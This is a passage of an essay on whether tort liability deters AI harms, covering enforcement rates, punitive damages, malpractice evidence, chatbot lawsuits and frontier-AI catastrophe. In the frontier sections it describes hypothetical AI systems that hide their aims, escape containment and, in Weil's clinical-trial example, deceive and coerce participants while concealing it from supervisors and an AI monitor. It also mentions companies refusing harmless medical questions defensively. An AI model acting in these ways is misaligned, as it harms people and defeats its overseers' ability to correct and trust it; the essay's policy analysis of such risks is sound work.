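These thresholds assume strict liability, under which the company also pays for the injuries that its precautions don't prevent. Under negligence, a company's expected liability drops to zero once it meets the standard of care (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). If a court regards the $5 million precaution as reasonable care, the company can take it and avoid its whole expected bill of $20 million × the enforcement rate. The company therefore takes the precaution once the rate exceeds 25 percent.

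This lower threshold depends on the court knowing which precautions a careful developer would take and whether the defendant took them. Negligence also gives a careful company no financial reason to limit how many people use its product, because it doesn't pay for injuries that happen despite its precautions.

### Multiplying the damages

The standard economic remedy for a low enforcement rate is to divide damages by that rate. At 2 percent, damages rise 50-fold, so the chatbot company would pay $50 million for each injury that led to a payment. It would pay for an average of 0.4 injuries a year, or $20 million a year, which equals the harm it causes. The precaution would again save it $10 million.

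Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a firm should pay more than the harm it does if it dumps toxic waste at night, but not if it causes the same harm in plain sight. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose hiring software quietly rejects older people should pay a larger multiple of the harm than a chatbot company whose victims have a record of every conversation.

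American law does almost the reverse. It bars punitive damages in disparate impact cases, and for intentional discrimination Title VII caps punitive damages and damages for distress at a combined $300,000 per person, even against the largest employers. Courts also generally require bad conduct before awarding punitive damages. Calandrillo (2012) argues that deterrence does not justify this requirement, because a careless company that escapes most claims has too little reason to be careful, whether or not anyone finds its behaviour offensive.

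The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple had sued their insurer for refusing to settle claims over a fatal car crash. Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, partly because of testimony that State Farm would face punishment in at most one out of every 50,000 such cases. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the award as excessive, saying this argument had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered. It added that few awards will be constitutional if the punitive damages are ten or more times the compensation.

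A ratio of nine to one makes the total payment ten times the harm, which is enough to offset an enforcement rate of 10 percent. At 2 percent, a court would need a ratio of 49 to one. If the court stopped at nine to one, the precaution would save the chatbot company $2 million, which is less than the precaution costs. In the Tesla case, the $243 million award was about 5.7 times Tesla's share of the losses, so it would offset an enforcement rate of about 18 percent. The Supreme Court acknowledged that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury is hard to detect, but it set no figure.

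Four years later, in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The jury may consider that harm only in deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the multiplier, which is meant to make one payment cover harms that led to no payment.

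The multiplier would be difficult to apply even without these rules, because nobody knows the enforcement rate for most algorithmic harms. If the true rate is 10 percent and a court assumes 2 percent, the company pays five times the harm it causes and might withdraw a useful product. The rate can also rise once damages go up, because larger awards attract lawyers.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, questions a more basic assumption of the usual argument, that a company faces the same chance of punishment however it behaves. Flagrant offenders are often easier to catch. Suppose the chatbot company would pay for 40 percent of the injuries it causes if it took no precaution, because its carelessness would be obvious, but only 10 percent if it took the precaution. Taking the precaution would then cut its expected payments from $8 million to $1 million. That saving exceeds the precaution's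 $5 million cost, so the company would take it without any multiplier. Craswell argues that a court would have to calculate a separate multiplier for each defendant to get the incentives exactly right, and few legal systems do so.

When harms are hidden, the enforcement rate may rise as the harm falls. Suppose a hiring vendor tests its software for age bias and corrects half of it, but the test results make the remaining bias easier to prove. If the harm falls from $20 million to $10 million while the enforcement rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, the vendor's expected payments rise from $400,000 to $500,000. The vendor would pay more because it made its product safer, and a multiplier based on an average enforcement rate would increase that penalty.

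### When regulation works better

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

- Companies may know more than public authorities about the dangers of their products and the cost of reducing them. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
- A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it could do. This favours regulation, especially for the largest possible harms from AI.
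- A company may escape suit. This also favours regulation.
- Administrative costs differ. Courts spend money only after harm has happened, while regulators must also supervise companies that never hurt anyone.

The chance that a company will avoid being sued is a strong reason to regulate hiring software. It is a weaker reason to regulate chatbots that encourage suicide, because families can often find the conversations.

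Shavell had already worked out how these considerations interact in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × h,

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the probability that the victim sues, and h is the harm. More spending makes accidents less likely. A company that could not pay for the full harm would replace h with the value of its assets. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average risk.

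Suppose two developers each cause expected harm of H ÷ x million dollars a year if they spend x million on safety. H is 4 for a homework helper and 100 for a companion chatbot. The sum of spending and harm is lowest when x is the square root of H, so the ideal amounts are $2 million and $10 million. A regulator that couldn't tell the developers apart would require each to spend about $7.2 million. Under liability alone, each developer would spend the square root of q × H, where q is the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

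| Policy | Homework helper spends | Companion chatbot spends | Total cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spending | $2.0m | $10.0m | $24.0m |
| Regulation alone | $7.2m | $7.2m | $28.8m |
| Liability alone, 64% enforcement | $1.6m | $8.0m | $24.6m |
| Both, 64% enforcement | $2.0m | $8.0m | $24.5m |
| Liability alone, 2% enforcement | $0.3m | $1.4m | $86.5m |
| Both, 2% enforcement | $7.2m | $7.2m | $28.8m |

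In this example, liability alone works better than regulation alone if the enforcement rate is above about 29 percent. When the rate is high, combining the two works best. The regulator can lower its standard to $2 million, which suits the homework helper, because the threat of lawsuits makes the companion chatbot's developer spend more. When the rate is very low, liability adds nothing because neither developer does more than the regulator requires.

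The model favors regulation by assuming that the regulator knows the average risk and that everyone complies. But regulation, like liability, is enforced only some of the time, and New York City's law on hiring tools shows how rare enforcement can be.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Damages are only part of what a lawsuit costs a company. The company pays its lawyers even if it wins, its executives spend days preparing testimony, and its customers may read about the case. Its market value may fall by more than the likely award because investors expect similar suits.

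In the chatbot example, the precaution prevents ten injuries a year, of which 0.2 would have led to a payment. For the $5 million to be worth spending, each such case would have to cost the company $25 million, including $1 million in damages and $24 million in other costs. That is plausible for a case about a teenager's death that makes the front page of national newspapers, but much less so for one about a rejected payroll clerk.

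Doctors have reasons to fear a suit even if they win. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a literature review by Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), cites data showing that 31 percent of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit, and that more than 70 percent of these suits led to no payment. The physicians still had to cope with stress, lost time and damage to their reputations.

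Insurance can strengthen or weaken deterrence. If an insurer checks a company's precautions and charges less for good ones, the company has a reason to take them before anyone is hurt. Shavell points out that if the insurer can't observe precautions, insurance dulls the incentive because the insurer pays for the harm. Malpractice insurance often works this way. Nora Freeman Engstrom notes in a 2015 review for the legal website Jotwell that doctors' premiums typically don't depend on their own claims records. Insurers face a similar difficulty with new AI models because they have little history on which to base prices.

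Discovery can also harm a company regardless of the award, because internal messages about a known danger may reach journalists, regulators and other victims' lawyers. A company that expects this might fix the danger, but it might also tell its staff to stop writing about it. Engstrom reports that many experts worry about the same effect in medicine, where fear of suits may discourage doctors from admitting errors their colleagues could learn from.

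Even a large award may barely affect a large company. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion when the Miami jury reached its verdict, so $243 million was about 0.02 percent of its value. The verdict matters more to Tesla as a guide to what the next jury might do.

### Hospitals after damage caps

If liability makes people more careful, injuries should increase when a legislature weakens it. Several American states did this for medical malpractice by capping damages for pain, distress and other losses without a market price. A cap lowers what a doctor can expect to pay and makes cases less attractive to contingency-fee lawyers.

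Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied five states that adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. They compared changes in patient safety there with changes in 26 states that didn't adopt caps in those years, using hospital discharge records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 measures of preventable problems. This comparison controls for national trends and fixed differences between the states.

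*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that preventable adverse events rose by about 16 percent, while malpractice payments per physician fell by about 31 percent. The increase in adverse events was gradual, and deaths didn't noticeably rise.

Engstrom reviewed an earlier draft, which put the increase at 10 to 15 percent, and was surprised that liability had so much effect. Few negligently injured patients sue, one in six valid claims brings no payment, and insurance covers most of the payments that are made. If the result is right, the simple formula understates deterrence, perhaps because doctors respond to how much litigation they think there is, or because hospitals invest less in safety when suits cost them less.

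The result has two weaknesses. The measures come from billing records, which miss many injuries. Also, only five states changed their laws, and Zabinski and Black acknowledge that something else that happened in those states could explain the increase.

Other research suggests that liability may do little to make care safer. Courtemanche and Garuccio drew on more than 100 pieces of evidence about malpractice reforms. They found good evidence that caps on damages reduce doctors' exposure to claims, but concluded that caps generally don't make patients' outcomes worse. In 2020, the health law scholar Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and reported that most found no statistically significant link between greater liability risk and better care.

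Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small to detect a moderate effect. He says the estimates in all but one of the relevant studies were consistent with caps making care worse, even where they weren't statistically significant. Courtemanche and Garuccio also recognise that a null result can mean either no effect or too little data. Both sides had some stake in the answer, since Needleman was arguing for changes to California's cap and the Kentucky Hospital Association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio's research. Malpractice liability may prevent some non-fatal injuries, but its effect is probably too small and inconsistent to appear in most studies.

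### Patients who cannot sue

A sharper test would compare patients who can sue with similar patients who can't. Settings that allow this comparison are rare, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out, but the American military provides one. Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but family members treated there can sue the government. Both groups can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

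Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate the effect of immunity from suits. They compared the gap between military and civilian hospitals for service members with the same gap for their families, because comparing the hospitals alone would mix the effect of liability with everything else that differs between them. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

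The study found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. The possibility of a suit therefore seems to have led doctors to provide extra care that didn't detectably help patients, though the study can't rule out small benefits. Tests and treatments that protect the doctor more than the patient are called defensive medicine.

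An AI company could respond to liability in the same way, by adding warnings, refusing harmless questions about medicine and attaching a hotline number to every sad message. These steps would be easy to describe to a jury, but they might help a suicidal user less than a model that handles long conversations well.

### Drivers and implant makers

No-fault car insurance offers an older test of whether liability makes people more careful. Several American states and some other places adopted it in the 1970s. Under no-fault, injured drivers claim from their own insurer and have a limited right, or none, to sue the other driver. If the threat of a suit makes people drive carefully, road deaths should have risen after the change.

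Some researchers found that road deaths increased markedly in New Zealand and Quebec, which largely abolished lawsuits over crash injuries. In the United States, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6 percent, but Paul Heaton and Eric Helland found no effect in 2008. Engstrom called the evidence from nearly a dozen studies mixed.

Even a clear result about drivers would be an uncertain guide to how software companies behave. Careless drivers can kill themselves or lose their licences, so they have strong reasons to be careful even if nobody can sue them. A hiring vendor's managers face no such danger from a biased score. On the other hand, companies can calculate expected costs much more deliberately than a driver approaching a junction.

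A study of medical implants shows that companies do respond to liability, though not always by making safer products. Around 1990, patients began suing the chemical company DuPont over jaw implants that another company had made. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. DuPont spent tens of millions of dollars successfully defending itself. It and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, because the possible legal bills were far larger than the profits.

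The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for implants fell by about 36 percent after this change, relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for the suppliers' own materials didn't change significantly, which makes sense because implants were a tiny part of their market. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers from many of these suits.

Galasso and Luo measured innovation rather than injuries, so their result doesn't show whether patients became safer. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, and others might have saved lives. But the effect was large even though the suppliers rarely lost in court, which supports the idea that the cost of defending a suit can matter more than the damages. A company that supplies a small part of an AI product, such as a free speech-recognition model, might react the same way if it could be sued over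 the whole product.

### The dispute over product liability

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers stop buying products they believe are dangerous, and regulators can penalise the makers or ban the products. Many victims also have insurance that pays for their treatment. If liability adds only a little safety, it may not be worth the expense, because lawyers and administration cost roughly a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. The paper reviews research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and finds no good evidence that lawsuits have made these products safer.

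John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year that the case for product liability was easy. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in markets and regulators, which have often missed dangers that lawsuits later exposed. They also thought a handful of studies could not support such a broad conclusion, and argued that product liability has value apart from deterrence because it lets injured people hold a manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that those who want to keep an expensive system should have to show that its benefits justify the cost.

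The sceptical argument is weaker for much of AI. Customers can punish a company only for dangers they know about, and a company usually learns of a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users before the public does. No American agency has to approve a general chatbot before its release. The market gives job applicants almost no protection from hiring software, because the vendor's customers are employers. An employer may never notice that it is missing good older candidates because of the software, and an applicant like Carol Denby can't choose a different vendor.

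So liability can add the most where customers and regulators do the least to make companies careful. In hiring, the enforcement rate is probably lowest in those same cases.

### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both announced new protections for minors soon after families sued them. The lawsuits may have prompted these changes, but the companies faced other pressures at the same time.

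| Date | Change | Related suit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces changes to its models for minors and reminders about time spent | Megan Garcia had sued within the previous day | National press coverage of her son's death |
| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation the same day |
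| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month, and launches them on September 29 | The Raines had sued on August 26 | 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies on August 25 |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 | More families had sued in September | Senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before |

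The speed of the first announcements is weak evidence that the suits caused the changes. A company can't build a separate model for teenagers in three days, so much of the work must have begun before the Texas suit. Character.AI added a suicide-prevention pop-up after the death of Garcia's son but before she sued. On August 4, 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks. The suits may have led these companies to announce their plans earlier without changing them. But the companies may also have started the work because they expected to be sued, in which case the dates would understate the effect of liability.

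Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is more informative, because the company lost users and part of its main product. The decision came a year after Garcia's suit and five months after Judge Conway let most of her claims proceed. The suit could still have influenced it, since the ruling made a large payment more likely. But in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had also demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI and other companies about their effects on children, and in October California adopted a law on companion chatbots. Character.AI attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but its lawyers would have had good reason to avoid suggesting that the old design was defective.

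Meta provides a rough comparison. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. No family was then suing Meta over a death linked to its chatbots, though it faced many suits over social media. Press coverage and political pressure therefore seem able to produce similar changes without a wrongful death suit.

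Those pressures are also hard to separate from the suits. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, and journalists could quote conversations from their complaints. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Without the suits, fewer senators might have heard about the deaths. The expected damages were probably a smaller concern. If each of the 33 coordinated cases cost OpenAI $10 million, the total would be about 2.5 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion.

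This kind of publicity depends on a death or another injury that people can easily understand. A biased hiring score rarely gets such publicity, so the experience of chatbot companies doesn't show that a few suits would affect hiring vendors the same way.

None of these announcements shows that fewer young people were harmed. To find out, researchers would need the companies' records of dangerous conversations from before and after each change, preferably for a feature that some users received earlier than others.

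The terms of a settlement can be better evidence that a lawsuit caused a company to change its product than the timing of the change. SafeRent's new limits on scoring voucher holders, for example, came directly from its settlement. Character.AI and Google have not published their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the families obtained any changes to the product.

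## Can liability restrain developers of frontier AI?

The suits against chatbot makers concern deaths and injuries for which a large company can afford to pay damages. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of the people who build these models worry about far larger harms, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and one in ten put the chance at 25 percent or higher. The prospect of paying damages does little to prevent such a disaster, because nobody could collect them afterward.

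### Damages beyond any company's means

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award, and the part it can't pay gives it no financial reason to be careful. Suppose a developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, and its model causes a $10 trillion loss. The developer would bear at most 5 percent of the loss, and the victims or the government would bear the rest. If the model caused human extinction, the developer would pay nothing, because no claimants or courts would remain.

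If the chance of this loss is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The developer expects to pay only $500 million, even if every victim would sue and win. A precaution that cost $2 billion and halved the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $250 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't take it. An emergency shutdown system that cut the loss from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save the developer nothing, because it would still pay $500 billion if the disaster happened.

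This affects incentives like a 5 percent enforcement rate, but courts can't correct it by multiplying the damages, because the developer has already paid everything it has. The developer still has a reason to take cheap precautions, since $500 million a year is a lot of money.

A loss of $10 trillion is realistic for a pandemic. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The losses from Hurricane Katrina, about $125 billion, are closer to what a leading developer could cover. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's October prospectus for its share sale that it had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale in November raised another $81 billion. But Anthropic needs this money for computing power, so much of it may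 be gone by the time a disaster happens. Its shares would probably collapse afterwards, making it hard to raise more.

Judges may further reduce the damages a developer has to pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

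### Disasters without warning

Liability usually makes companies more careful through repeated cases. A carmaker that pays for several crashes learns roughly what the next one will cost, and so do its insurers and rivals. An AI disaster might happen without smaller accidents coming first. Someone who uses a model to design a virus could succeed at the first attempt, and a model that hid its aims until it could act on them would seem harmless until then. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability handles such cases badly. Nobody can sue until the disaster has injured someone, and by then the damage is more than the developer can pay for.

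Some dangers also arise before a company releases anything. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines, whose owners could sue for negligence. But if the worm had only almost escaped, nobody outside the company would have a claim, and probably none of them would know about it.

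Developers increasingly use unreleased models for their own work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that misaligned models (those that don't behave as their developers intend) could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later ones. Such a flaw might pass through several generations of models before it hurt anyone, and a claimant would then struggle to trace its origin.

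A thief could also steal an unreleased model. Liability gives a company a reason to improve its security, but Weil doubts that any private company can keep out a determined foreign government's hackers. He thinks security rules and direct government help may be necessary.

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, although judges rarely add new activities to this category. The doctrine suits dangers inside the laboratory unusually well, because courts usually don't apply it to manufacturers that have already sold the dangerous object. A claim over a model that escaped during testing would therefore fit better than one over a model that a customer misused.

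### Misuse by other people

If terrorists use a model to make a weapon, the model's developer will argue that the terrorists caused the harm. Courts generally accept this argument when the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers will find it hard to call such crimes unforeseeable, because they have been predicting them for years. Anthropic told investors that people could use its models to attack infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

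However, a claim can fail even if the crime was foreseeable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society or hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could disagree about AI developers in the same way.

The victim must also find out that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was used, let alone which one. Investigators would look much harder after a major attack, but they might find that the attackers had used models from three companies for different steps.

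A developer can contribute to harm too indirectly for a court to hold it liable. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes a scenario in which Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI rushes out a product to stay ahead, and that product hurts someone. Weil thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable, even though Meta contributed to the harm.

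### Negligence without a standard of care

A court judging whether an engineer designed a bridge carefully can consult detailed codes, but almost no case law covers general-purpose AI models, and developers' safety practices are still changing. Courts could rely on industry standards and expert witnesses, but Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that many leading experts have close professional and social ties to AI developers.

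A $100 million precaution against a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows how to measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. Two honest experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and the jury would have to choose between them.

Weil also argues that negligence gives companies little reason to invent better safety practices, because it requires them only to follow established ones. He considers this serious because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Under strict liability, by contrast, a developer could profit from research that prevented harm.

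The standard of care may become clearer. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Claimants could then compare what a company did with what it had promised, although a company that expected this might promise less.

### Rivals

A developer that slows down to test its model may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by rushing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. He cites Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming with or without him.

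According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Anthropic also told investors that more safety testing could affect its competitive position, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

If every developer had to pay for the harm it caused, careful developers would be at less of a disadvantage. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and this "judgment-proof problem" favours poorer companies. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion and a start-up worth $5 billion each run a 1 percent risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The large developer expects to pay $5 billion and the start-up $50 million, so the start-up has much less reason to spend on safety.

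Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if companies decide what to release by estimating their own liability, the ones that underestimate the danger will release the most. Foreign developers may worry even less about liability, because an American court can't easily collect from a company that has few assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's court judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

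### Should liability come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation, an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They would probably prefer regulation to lawsuits if they had to choose. They want lawsuits to fill the gap until regulation arrives, and to reinforce regulation afterwards. Courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that broke one would risk damages as well as a fine. Courts can also respond to dangers that a regulator didn't foresee, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than a single agency.

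Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. He argues that developers gain from making models more capable while other people bear most of the risk, and that the usual remedy is to make developers pay for that risk. A government can tax carbon dioxide because it knows roughly how much damage each ton does, although it can't trace a flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks nobody can say how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds, but he expects that investigators will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system. He therefore thinks it makes sense to charge the developer after an injury occurs.

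He also thinks that companies would voluntarily adopt most sensible safety rules if they expected to pay for harm. A regulator would have to write those rules in advance, whereas a jury at least knows how one system failed.

Van der Merwe and colleagues object that courts develop the law slowly, partly because so many cases settle. Weil agrees, and wants legislatures to establish strict liability and larger damages in advance, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. But his plan depends on getting legislators to act in time, which is also the main difficulty with regulation.

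They also worry that strict liability would discourage useful products. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in harm, but its developer could earn only $1 billion from it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it wouldn't release the model, even though releasing it would leave society $8 billion better off. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits than let the developer leave others to pay for the harm. That works if the government can identify the benefits well enough to pay for them.

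Weil himself lists several things liability can't do. It doesn't reward a company for safety research that its rivals can copy, so he supports prizes and public funding. It is poorly suited to election interference, where nobody has a specific injury to claim for. It also does little to deter governments, which are often immune from suits and whose officials care more about votes than damages. If a government took over the leading developers, liability would lose most of its effect.

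The two sides agree that existing law can't deter the largest disasters. They disagree mainly about whether legislators can fix the law. The answer depends on how often smaller accidents reveal catastrophic risks.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed exempting AI companies from liability, telling a congressional committee that holding AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus also supports liability, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) he objects that some people on the libertarian right are using it as an argument against regulation. Weil's case for liability doesn't require choosing between liability and regulation, since he wants other policies to cover what liability can't.

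### Punitive damages for near misses

A court may be unable to collect damages after a catastrophe, so Weil proposes collecting them earlier. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the accident shows that the harm could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In his example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

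Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 million. If only one in ten incidents carrying that risk leads to a suit, the court must award $1 billion in that suit to cover all ten. The amount rises quickly as awards become rarer.

| Share of such incidents that lead to an award | Punitive damages needed in each award |
|---|---|
| All | $100 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
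| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion |

In the last row, a developer with $500 billion can't pay the award, so it is again judgment-proof. The same calculation applies to risky releases that happen to hurt nobody. If only one dangerous release in ten produced a near miss, and the victims always sued, the award would also have to be $1 billion.

Current law would block most of these awards. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The participants would also receive 200 times their ordinary damages, far above the single-digit ratios the Supreme Court prefers. The Court did uphold a ratio of 526 to 1 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did. But in 2007 it explained that the potential harm in that case was harm to the person suing, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to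 the lawsuit. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but they can't change the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the damages would work even if courts allowed them. Accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk may be hard to identify, and juries' estimates of the risk would vary widely. If one jury put it at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, the first would award $100 million and the second $10 million for the same accident. Companies would be unsure what to fix, and they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

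Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such estimates, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. That is true, but a regulator can apply one estimate to all companies and revise it, whereas each jury must make its own.

Settlements could weaken the scheme too. A participant who lost $100,000 might settle privately for $2 million, and the company would pay a tenth of what Weil's formula requires. Weil also acknowledges that the cheapest way to avoid small accidents may not reduce the large risk. In the clinical trial, for instance, a developer could stop its system from recruiting volunteers without finding out why it deceived people.

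### Making the whole industry pay

Friedman proposes that if a company can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He models this on the funds through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. If five developers could each pay $500 billion, together they could cover 25 percent of a $10 trillion loss, instead of the 5 percent that one could cover alone.

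He expects the arrangement to change how rivals behave, because a developer that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster has a reason to watch that competitor and share safety techniques with it. Developers might agree on safety standards and outside audits, or insure one another and charge careless ones higher premiums. Developers usually know more about one another's technology than regulators do.

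One objection is that companies will take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the company responsible has spent everything it has, so that company faces the same bill as it does now. He would consider exceptions, for example if a bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let a foreign competitor buy the company's technology.

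Dividing the bill is a harder problem. Friedman suggests charging riskier companies more, and estimating risk from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These figures measure how much AI a company builds and sells, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same amount as before. The formula would mainly reward developers for being smaller. The pool might also hold less money than expected, because a catastrophe caused by one developer would probably reduce the value of every developer.

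The plan also needs political support. Friedman would consider exempting rival companies from competition law so that they can cooperate on safety. In a September 2026 post that Marcus quotes, Senator Josh Hawley attacked the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies and called for making them liable instead. Friedman also admits that his plan does little if courts rarely find the first company liable.

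### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a dangerous model, with more cover required for more capable models. Weil likes this because the developer would have to persuade an insurer more cautious than itself that the model was safe. The developer couldn't release the model if no insurer would sell it an affordable policy and its investors wouldn't set aside enough money instead. It would also start paying for the risk immediately, which would discourage developers who expect never to lose a lawsuit.

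He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. In practice, it would work much like a licence from a private company.

Insurance can't cover the largest losses. An insurer that charged $100 million a year to cover a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion loss would break even on average, but it would need $10 trillion to pay the claim. The insurance broker Aon put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at roughly $700 billion at the end of 2024. Insurers therefore normally limit what they will pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be unable to price a disaster with no precedent, and that some researchers think insurers do less to make customers careful than people often suppose.

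Compulsory insurance looks more useful for disasters costing billions of dollars, such as a computer worm that disables hospitals. A small developer couldn't pay for the damage on its own, but insurers could, and they already have experience with cyberattacks.

### The government as insurer of last resort

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, a power company buys private insurance for each nuclear site, with coverage currently at about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor's operator contributes up to a fixed amount, which brings the total available for compensation to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to help victims who had not been compensated.

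Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the act as an example of how legislation can change liability. Weil thinks it is a bad model for AI, because a limit on liability leaves the public to bear the risk of the worst disasters. He considers such a limit more defensible for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make a reactor safe. But they can't write rules that would make frontier AI safe, so he wants developers to keep as much of the risk as possible.

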